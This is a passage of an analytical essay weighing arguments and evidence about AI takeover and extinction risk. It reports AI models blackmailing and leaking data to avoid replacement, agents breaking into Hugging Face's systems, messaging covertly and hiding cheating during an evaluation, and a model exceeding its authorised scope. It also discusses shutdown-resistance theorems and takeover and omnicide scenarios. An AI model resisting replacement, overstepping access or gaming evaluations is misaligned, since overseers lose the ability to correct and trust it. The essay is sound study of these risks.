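Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically able to. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, which is the claim that matters most for a takeover.

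### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad, whose doubts about the intelligence explosion came up earlier, turns to the motive in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that writers on AI risk slide between claims of very different strength:

1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
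3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization can be true without Goal Pursuit. Most people pursue some money and power, but very few want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting a takeover needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while its defenders mostly argue for Goal Realization.

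The motive premise needs less than this, because one such system is enough. If developers built 200 superintelligent systems and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of seeking control over humanity, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87 per cent. Assuming independence makes this figure too high, because many AI systems are copies or close relatives of a few models and would tend to share the same aims. If only one system in 200 made an attempt, the others might help to stop it. Thorstad's distinction still matters, because someone has to show that the chance for each system is 1 per cent and not one in a billion.

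The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned AI and that misaligned AI will seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument works only if the AI puts far too little weight on human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that it outweighs the loss.

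Researchers have found many small examples of misaligned goals. In one experiment, an agent received rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these results but notes that many such examples come from very simple systems. He expects broader training to narrow the range of such errors.

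Thorstad also doubts that a superintelligence would take its instructions as literally as the machines in the standard stories do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined one that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. It refused, replying that the goal was to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

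This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence about what they would do. In Soares's story of the altered tests, the system could state what its users wanted and still did something else. Broader training is also limited, because developers cannot safely include a real opportunity to take over the world. We are therefore uncertain how an AI would use such an opportunity, but Thorstad can fairly say that this uncertainty isn't evidence for a catastrophe.

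Thorstad's objections to the theorems are more technical. He points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity. In the theorems, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an AI whose goal was to save the whales would want power in that sense. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, adds that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A defender could answer that an AI that resists shutdown is already hard to correct, whatever it wants. That is true, but then the theorems help explain why a takeover would be hard to stop without showing why an AI would attempt one.

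Thorstad also tests the counting of outcomes with a thought experiment in which "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown outcome. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the AI can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland contains 12 outcomes and staying in the real world leads to three, the best of the 15 lies in Dreamland 80 per cent of the time. By the logic of the theorems, most AIs would choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. A defender will probably reply that a clever AI would see that all the sheep are much alike. But that would mean the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what an AI would choose, including when one of the options is shutdown.

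This seems to be his most damaging point against the theorems taken alone. A defender can reply that real-world outcomes, unlike sheep in a dream, differ in how much energy, matter and computing power they contain, and that these differences are relevant to many goals. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on facts about which goals an AI is likely to have, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such facts.

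Finally, Thorstad asks why it should matter what an AI would do if its values were shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would give him more harmful ones without making him more likely to choose one. Training does not assign an AI's values at random either.

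Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training mathematically in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, since it excludes goals that training would have ruled out. But it still treats the remaining goals as roughly equally likely, and he would say that a system capable of moral learning is much more likely to end up with some of them than with others.

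### Grace's counterarguments

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace looks for gaps in the argument, though she doesn't claim they are impossible to fill. She starts with the term "goal-directed". The purest kind of goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of value. Such a system has a reason to control everything that could affect its score. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but if both are maximisers and energy is scarce, they will fight over the energy.

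No physical system is a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would be impossibly large. Grace describes a range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by funding research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She thinks useful AI could stay near the modest end of this range. A household robot could run on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy.

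Businesses will want AI that pursues goals, because it saves them from planning every step. But Grace argues that if maximisers are as destructive as the theory implies, they will also cause smaller disasters for their owners, who will prefer something tamer. Many employers similarly prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

Defenders of the takeover argument sometimes reply that an inconsistent system will tend to make itself more consistent, because inconsistency leads to losses. If an AI prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it had the fruit it started with and less money. An AI that noticed this would have a reason to change its preferences. Grace accepts that there is pressure to become consistent but doubts that it always produces a maximiser.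 In her example, an entity ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

In 2022 she described one possible future in which people mostly wanted tools like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That scenario now looks dated. AI companies have since built agents that pursue a task through many steps, so demand for goal-directed AI has turned out to be strong. Her distinction between such agents and maximisers still holds, because an agent can work on a company's software all day without having goals for the rest of the universe.

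Grace's other main objection is that slightly wrong values might not be disastrous. People disagree about what matters, even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. So even if nobody can align AI perfectly, the result wouldn't necessarily be disastrous. That depends on how close developers can get and how close is close enough, and nobody knows either answer.

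Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. Leaving out a single element, such as our dislike of boredom, might make the ideal future one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But image generators, which learn from huge numbers of photographs, almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory or a philosopher listing values may leave out a whole feature, but a system trained on many examples makes smaller mistakes.

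The analogy works well for an AI's knowledge but less well for its aims. Anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but developers cannot inspect an AI's aims in the same way. An AI might understand human values very accurately and use that understanding only to predict people, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Grace acknowledges a version of this problem, granting that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right goals until it is free, and that its real goals could then be almost anything. Her optimism depends on avoiding such systems.

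She also notes that incentives keep most cruel people from doing much harm, so an AI with somewhat worse values might behave well for the same reason. She expects this to work less well for more capable creatures. The replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, explain that deterrence keeps peace between states because each can hurt the other, and that it is unclear whether people could deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are.

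### What AI agents have done

In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested 16 existing AI models from several companies. They gave each model a harmless business goal and access to email at a fictional company. In some versions, the model then received information that the company planned to replace it or that the company's direction now conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer sometimes responded by doing serious harm, including blackmail and leaking confidential information, although nobody had told them to.

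These results support a modest form of instrumental convergence, in which an ordinary goal can lead some models to harm people to avoid being replaced. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful acts were among the few ways for the model to protect its position. The tests don't show how often models would behave this way in normal use, and blackmailing one executive to avoid replacement is much less extreme than seeking control over humanity.

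Readers can easily miss how much testers contribute to a result. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that we learn more about ourselves than about language models from these stories. It examines one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being human. GPT-4 made up the lie, but according to the transcripts, the researchers had told it to hire someone and given it a false name, an account and a credit card. They also prompted it when it lost track of the task.

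The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is harder to explain in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company's real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

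The agents therefore seem to have had a narrow goal and to have used another company's computers as a means to it. This is a small-scale example of the pattern Omohundro predicted. It is also evidence against the hope that useful agents will remain like Grace's household robot, which never looks for new ways to reach its goal. But nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents sought lasting control over anything. Once they understood the scoring, they would have had no obvious further use for Hugging Face. A system with a larger, more open-ended goal might not stop there, but we cannot learn from the incident whether anyone will build one.

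Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two people who say they have no special expertise in AI, is more sceptical about the same events. It sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and regards their secret communication and covered-up cheating as learned tactics. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. This explanation may well be correct, but a learned tactic can be as dangerous as a chosen one. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AI learns its tactics in training.

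OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, has shown a related problem. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had decided not to go ahead with the public release planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. A model can overstep its authority in the course of completing a task, so this isn't evidence that it seeks power for its own ends. It does count against the idea that more capable models will respect limits because they understand them better. The decision also shows that a developer can notice such behaviour and hold a model back, at least while the model is weak enough for tests to reveal what it does.

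## Whether an attempt would succeed, and whether people would survive it

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it learned from testing what the model did. The success premise is about a much stronger system that is better than its testers at nearly everything, including hiding its actions. Whether such a system could take and keep control of the world depends partly on how the takeover would happen. One system might seize control suddenly, many systems might act together, or people might gradually hand over control until they could not take it back.

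### A sudden seizure by one system

In an interview with NDTV, Stuart Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and said a positive answer seemed extraordinarily difficult to find. In his fast scenario, machines decide that humans are a threat and change the physical world in ways people may not even understand. He suggested they might divert the sun's radiation for a few days or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

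Nobody knows whether any intelligence could do these things, so the examples are weak evidence, but the general point doesn't depend on them. A beginner who plays chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But chess starts with equal forces. A grandmaster who gives up a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent amateur, and people would also start with an advantage, because they control nearly all the world's factories, armies and power stations.

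A sudden takeover therefore requires a lead big enough to make up for this disadvantage. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. It is most plausible in a fast intelligence explosion. If one developer is six months ahead of its rivals when AI research becomes ten times faster, its lead becomes worth five years of progress at the old pace. If progress stays slow, other developers and governments will have AI nearly as good, and they can use it to resist.

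Military analysts have debated how much such a lead would matter. Rendall and colleagues report worries that superintelligence could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence, so that its nuclear weapons no longer deterred anyone. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countries could defeat these approaches with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect any advantage to be brief because spies would copy it. These arguments are about one country using superintelligence against another, but an AI acting for itself would also have to deal with nuclear-armed submarines.

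### Many systems acting together

Several AI systems might succeed where one would fail. Rendall and colleagues note that AIs can copy themselves, so they could outnumber people as well as outthink them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), a philosophical study of what a takeover would involve, Adam Bales adds that people already use AI to drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones. If AI spreads further, a group of systems could start with a great deal of power that people had given them.

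The AI systems would still have to cooperate with each other. Bales thinks this depends on whether they have better ways of making agreements with each other than with people, and on whether people have anything to offer them. If the systems want different things, people might form alliances with some against others. Cooperation is easier for copies of the same model, which probably share aims. But being able to communicate does not guarantee that agents will act together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves without permission, but hundreds of others in the same evaluation did not join in.

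### A gradual handover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well, they say, partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work and the thinking. They consider this dependence on people the more important reason, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

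Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. The early signs could also be misleading, because in a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from two economists, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete.

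Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live mainly on oil revenue already need their citizens less, so they can be less attentive to them. Even a dictator depends on security forces that might refuse an order, but automated forces might never refuse. AI surveillance could also allow a government to stop a protest before it began.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers disappears with them. But if AI systems could spread such an ideology among themselves, it could survive without human followers.

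Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies would also have more money to spend on influencing voters and politicians.

In Russell's slow scenario, an office worker teaches an AI to do his job and is then fired, and the same thing happens at every level until AI runs the organisation. People who no longer do the thinking gradually lose the ability to do it, which makes them even more dependent on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single culprit or decisive event. It would therefore be hard to say when people should stop it.

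This route does not depend on the motive premise. It would remain open even if every AI did exactly what its user asked, so Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking are no reason to think people are safer from it. But it is not a takeover in the strict sense as long as people consent to each step.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly resist. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, conflict and changes of attitude. He expects the most serious disruption to come partly from people reacting to the AI they think is coming. The local campaigns that stopped American data centres are a small example of such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to organise, but their reasons apply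 mostly to later stages, when companies and governments no longer need human workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when people can still strike and vote governments out.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another reply, asks why people could not deal with these problems as they appear. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might give them more of what they want than they could get themselves. That may be true, but people would have to know the AI shared their aims before they lost the ability to overrule it.

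### Whether AI power means human powerlessness

AI systems could become very powerful without people losing power. Bales distinguishes power-to, the ability to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. If a researcher cures cancer and becomes rich, she gains power-to, but so do the patients who recover. But if one person gains illegitimate power-over another, the other loses power by definition.

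The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, the means for an AI to achieve its own goals. It would be a mistake to argue that AI will seek power, that one side's power is the other side's loss, and that people will therefore lose theirs, because the second step uses "power" in a different sense, power over others.

Looking for a better argument, Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose out: "domination", where AI holds illegitimate power over people; "incapacitation", where people lose the ability to build good lives; and "disenfranchisement", where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. These need not occur together. For example, if people kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live very well and still have no say in most of what civilisation did.

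An AI might want to control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But a weak AI could not control them, and a sufficiently strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves steadily, it will probably pass through this zone. But Bales says the zone may not exist, because any AI strong enough to control people might already be too strong to need to.

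Within the zone, an AI would still have to choose between force and trade. Countries often trade for goods they could try to seize, because war is expensive and they might lose. People attacked by an AI would fight back with whatever other AI they controlled. Paying people to work might be safer for the AI, although an employer with enough economic power could dominate them without force.

An AI could also harm people without trying to control them, by taking land and energy that they need. This danger depends mainly on whether the AI has what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales, and not on the Goldilocks zone. An AI that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit or deadline, could always use more resources, while one that has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute has no use for the world's resources. Modest goals are not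 completely safe, since many systems that each take a little could together strip an area of its resources.

Bales concludes that if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right about AI's abilities and goals, the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled. His doubts are significant because he has them even after assuming, for the sake of argument, that AI will gain substantial power and will not care about human flourishing. However, companies have a reason to build AI with at least one kind of broad goal, because businesses usually want more profit every year.

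### Limits outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect AI's effects to be profound but slow. In their view, many limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Drugs designed by a better program, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials.

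They also separate what AI can do from what happens when people use it. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, a few people adopt them, and then organisations adapt. Each stage has its own delays. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems with keeping it are obvious. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise criticise writers who imagine that AGI will dissolve human institutions.

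This is a good argument against expecting AI to transform the economy in a few months, but it is less reassuring about an AI that acts without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation. Slow adoption would leave a hostile AI with fewer factories and weapons to take over, but it would not stop the AI from entering computers that nobody had given it access to.

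Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first giving it the right goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this view deeply wrong and argues that AI's effects could be gradual at first but not stay gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress will stop at the stage they describe, and they say they do not know what comes afterwards. Their argument therefore applies best to the coming years or decades, whereas the success premise has no deadline. They would answer that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, but that is an objection to the capability premise.

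They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they make a similar prediction about forecasting. If they are wrong about persuasion, a hostile AI could get people to act for it and would need fewer robots.

Defenders can also use AI. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, models like Mythos are getting very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Criminals and hostile governments will use them to break into important systems, but Mozilla has already used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Fixing a vulnerability stops every attacker, human or AI, from exploiting it, but only on systems where the fix is installed. The slow adoption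 that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore affects defenders as well, since an organisation that takes decades to replace its computers may not install a fix in time.

Breaking into a computer is only a small part of taking over the world. An AI would also have to keep its access after people noticed, and then turn it into lasting control of physical things such as power stations.

### Ways in which AI could kill everyone

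Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to answer people who hear about human extinction from AI and ask, "But how?" (Tsimerman is the mathematician whose safety institute Gowers now advises.) By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. This gives five classes, and they put any case that fits several into the first one it matches. They tell a story for each:

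- Nobody intends to kill. Robots gain legal rights and come to do nearly all the work, until people are a small minority of consumers and voters. Farmland becomes more profitable as a site for solar panels, and most people starve.
- States intend to kill. Rival countries program their drones to retaliate automatically. Each attack triggers a larger one, and the machines keep fighting as the populations die.
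- An institution intends to kill. Robotics companies that no longer need the outside world go to war with governments. One releases a disease, hoping to use a vaccine as a bargaining chip, and the bargaining fails.
- Individuals intend to kill. Groups that want humanity to end rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out. Some of them believe that they are bringing justice for past genocides or for damage to the environment.
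- An AI intends to kill. A social media system that wants to survive obtains a more general AI, and together they seize the internet and many of the world's robots. People fight a war over whether to accept their rule. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs no longer need them and use them as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide (the killing of all humans) as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people, as in the drone and vaccine stories. They leave out slower extinction through falling birth rates.

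The stories are possible futures rather than forecasts, and each requires many things to go wrong in turn. In three of the five, AI is mainly a weapon that people use, so preventing it from seeking power would not prevent those deaths. The story with no intent to kill resembles the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Only the last story follows the takeover argument from beginning to end, and even there people survive the takeover itself.

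### Whether a takeover would lead to extinction

Killing everyone is much harder than defeating everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that extinction needs a separate explanation because people live in many different places and conditions, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. A catastrophe that killed 99.9 per cent of eight billion people would leave eight million alive. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why those people could not survive and recover.

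The difficulty of killing everyone would be a strong reason to expect survivors if the AI stopped paying attention after the catastrophe. Survivors of a plague or a war can rebuild because the disaster ends. Under the success premise, however, the AI's control lasts, so a hostile AI could keep searching for survivors indefinitely. This difficulty therefore protects people best against an AI that fails to gain lasting control, or one that gains it and has no further reason to harm them.

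An AI might have reasons to keep people alive. It might need them to run mines and repair machines, as Butler thought, but only until robots could do the work. It might also fear retaliation. Bales suggests that if people had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first strike, even a selfish AI might leave them enough of the Earth to live well. That protection would last only as long as the weapons still worked against an AI that kept improving.

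If an AI cared even a little about people, that might protect them for longer. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. An AI with badly flawed values might still care enough about people to do that. The argument is weakest for the early period, when the AI's first mines, factories and power plants would have to be on Earth and would compete with people for land and energy.

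MIRI thinks a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations" (quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*, 2025). Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the AI would neither hate nor love you, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else." People have similarly wiped out species by clearing forests for farmland, without hating the animals that lived there. Kulveit and colleagues reach a related conclusion without assuming that any AI seeks power. They argue that people with no money or influence may be unable to keep the large amounts of land, energy and food they need.

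The side-effect argument is convincing for an AI whose goals require unlimited resources and give no weight to human life. It is much weaker for an AI with limited goals, or with even a slight preference for leaving people alone. Nobody knows which kind developers would build, so extinction after a takeover is a serious possibility but not a certainty. Survivors would not be safe either, because under lasting AI control they would depend on the AI continuing to prefer them alive, or at least never having a use for what they needed to live.

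## How likely a takeover is said to be, and what the numbers are worth

In September 2026 news outlets around the world repeated Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him as saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which means by 2036. But Shendruk later describes the estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, and a summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "the next decade" to "this decade". If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent chance by 2036 would be about 4 per cent by the end of 2030.

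### What a number has to specify

An estimate needs a defined event as well as a date, because people mean different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of them. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so an AI accident that cost as much would count. Scribner included a chart of these estimates in his article on how AI could kill us all, where a reader could easily mistake them for chances of extinction.

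Some estimates also depend on a condition. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was a one-in-five chance of having neither, that scenario would add 14 percentage points to his overall estimate.

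One person can therefore give very different figures without changing her mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that governments will slow AI down. She gives superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of existing by 2046 without a slowdown and a 20 per cent chance with one, which averages out at 50. If it exists, she thinks a takeover by 2046 is 40 per cent likely, and she expects half of all takeovers to end in extinction. She can then truthfully say any of these things:

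- The chance of extinction from a takeover by 2046 is 10 per cent.
- The chance of a takeover by 2046 is 20 per cent.
- If nobody slows AI down, the chance of a takeover by 2046 is 32 per cent.
- If superintelligence exists by 2046, the chance of a takeover by then is 40 per cent.

If one newspaper printed her lowest figure and another her highest, readers might think that she had become four times as worried.

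### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. He asked how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so people could survive one. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

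He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. They don't have to be superintelligent.

His steps follow the order of the takeover argument, from capability to motive to success, and he combined their probabilities in the same way.

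| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
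| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On these numbers, AI systems that seek power are more than twice as likely to do a trillion dollars of damage as to disempower humanity. If we assume that the systems become possible and affordable, the final figure rises from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the steps. Small changes to the steps are enough to do this. Raising only the two 40 per cent steps to 57 per cent each would have doubled the estimate.

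He didn't claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for every step, the answer ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and he said his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent, then decided that 4 per cent would be more accurate. This is close to Carlsmith's result, but two people working through the same steps may share blind spots.

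### Four ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other end. In *AI Survival Stories* they ask what could save humanity, and describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
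- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The authors compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head means survival. They estimate the risk by multiplying together the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the ones before it have failed.

If each of the four safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them fail and destruction follows is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each one only a 10 per cent chance of working gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A strong optimist who gives each one a 90 per cent chance gets 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A ninefold difference in each safeguard's chance of failing thus becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction.

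People can also be more confident in some safeguards than in others. In one example from Cappelen and colleagues, a person gives alignment a 50 per cent chance of working, oversight 40, a ban 20 and a technical barrier 10, which makes the chance of destruction 21.6 per cent. In another, a person gives each safeguard between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues put the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower end should be about 32, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

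They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that either kind of plateau will save us. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, you would need to be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would work if the plateaus failed. They think that much confidence is hard to justify, given the difficulties facing every safeguard. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying which safeguard they rely on. But someone who trusts one of the four safeguards, perhaps because she thinks superintelligence is impossible, can use the same calculation and get a very low risk.

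Cappelen and colleagues' 6.25 per cent can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent, even though the figures look similar. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out a future in which AI rules politically but allows people a good deal of personal freedom, which could still be a takeover.

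### Whether long chains give low answers

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares argued that Carlsmith's figure was much too low, partly because of the method used. People who want to seem reasonable tend to assign about 50 per cent to any uncertain step, so multiplying n steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. For six steps, that is 1.6 per cent. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

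His example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump even odds at each stage, which put the chance of winning the nomination at about 2 per cent, but Trump won it. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50 per cent.

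Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result, however many steps there are, if each probability takes proper account of the earlier steps. But people may not raise the later probabilities enough. In Carlsmith's case, if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, that would be strong evidence that people were controlling it poorly.

Carlsmith had anticipated this problem and tried a version with only three steps, which he put at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The result was still about 5 per cent, although he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. He also replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen, so multiplying several small probabilities is right. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought three steps was close to the minimum for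 AI, because advanced AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail.

Soares also argued that the estimate depends on whether one lists the requirements for catastrophe or for survival. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent, so catastrophe looks very likely. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, for example if they had only 15 years but the problem was easy. That is a good reply, but it also applies to his own list. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six of his steps, and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for this.

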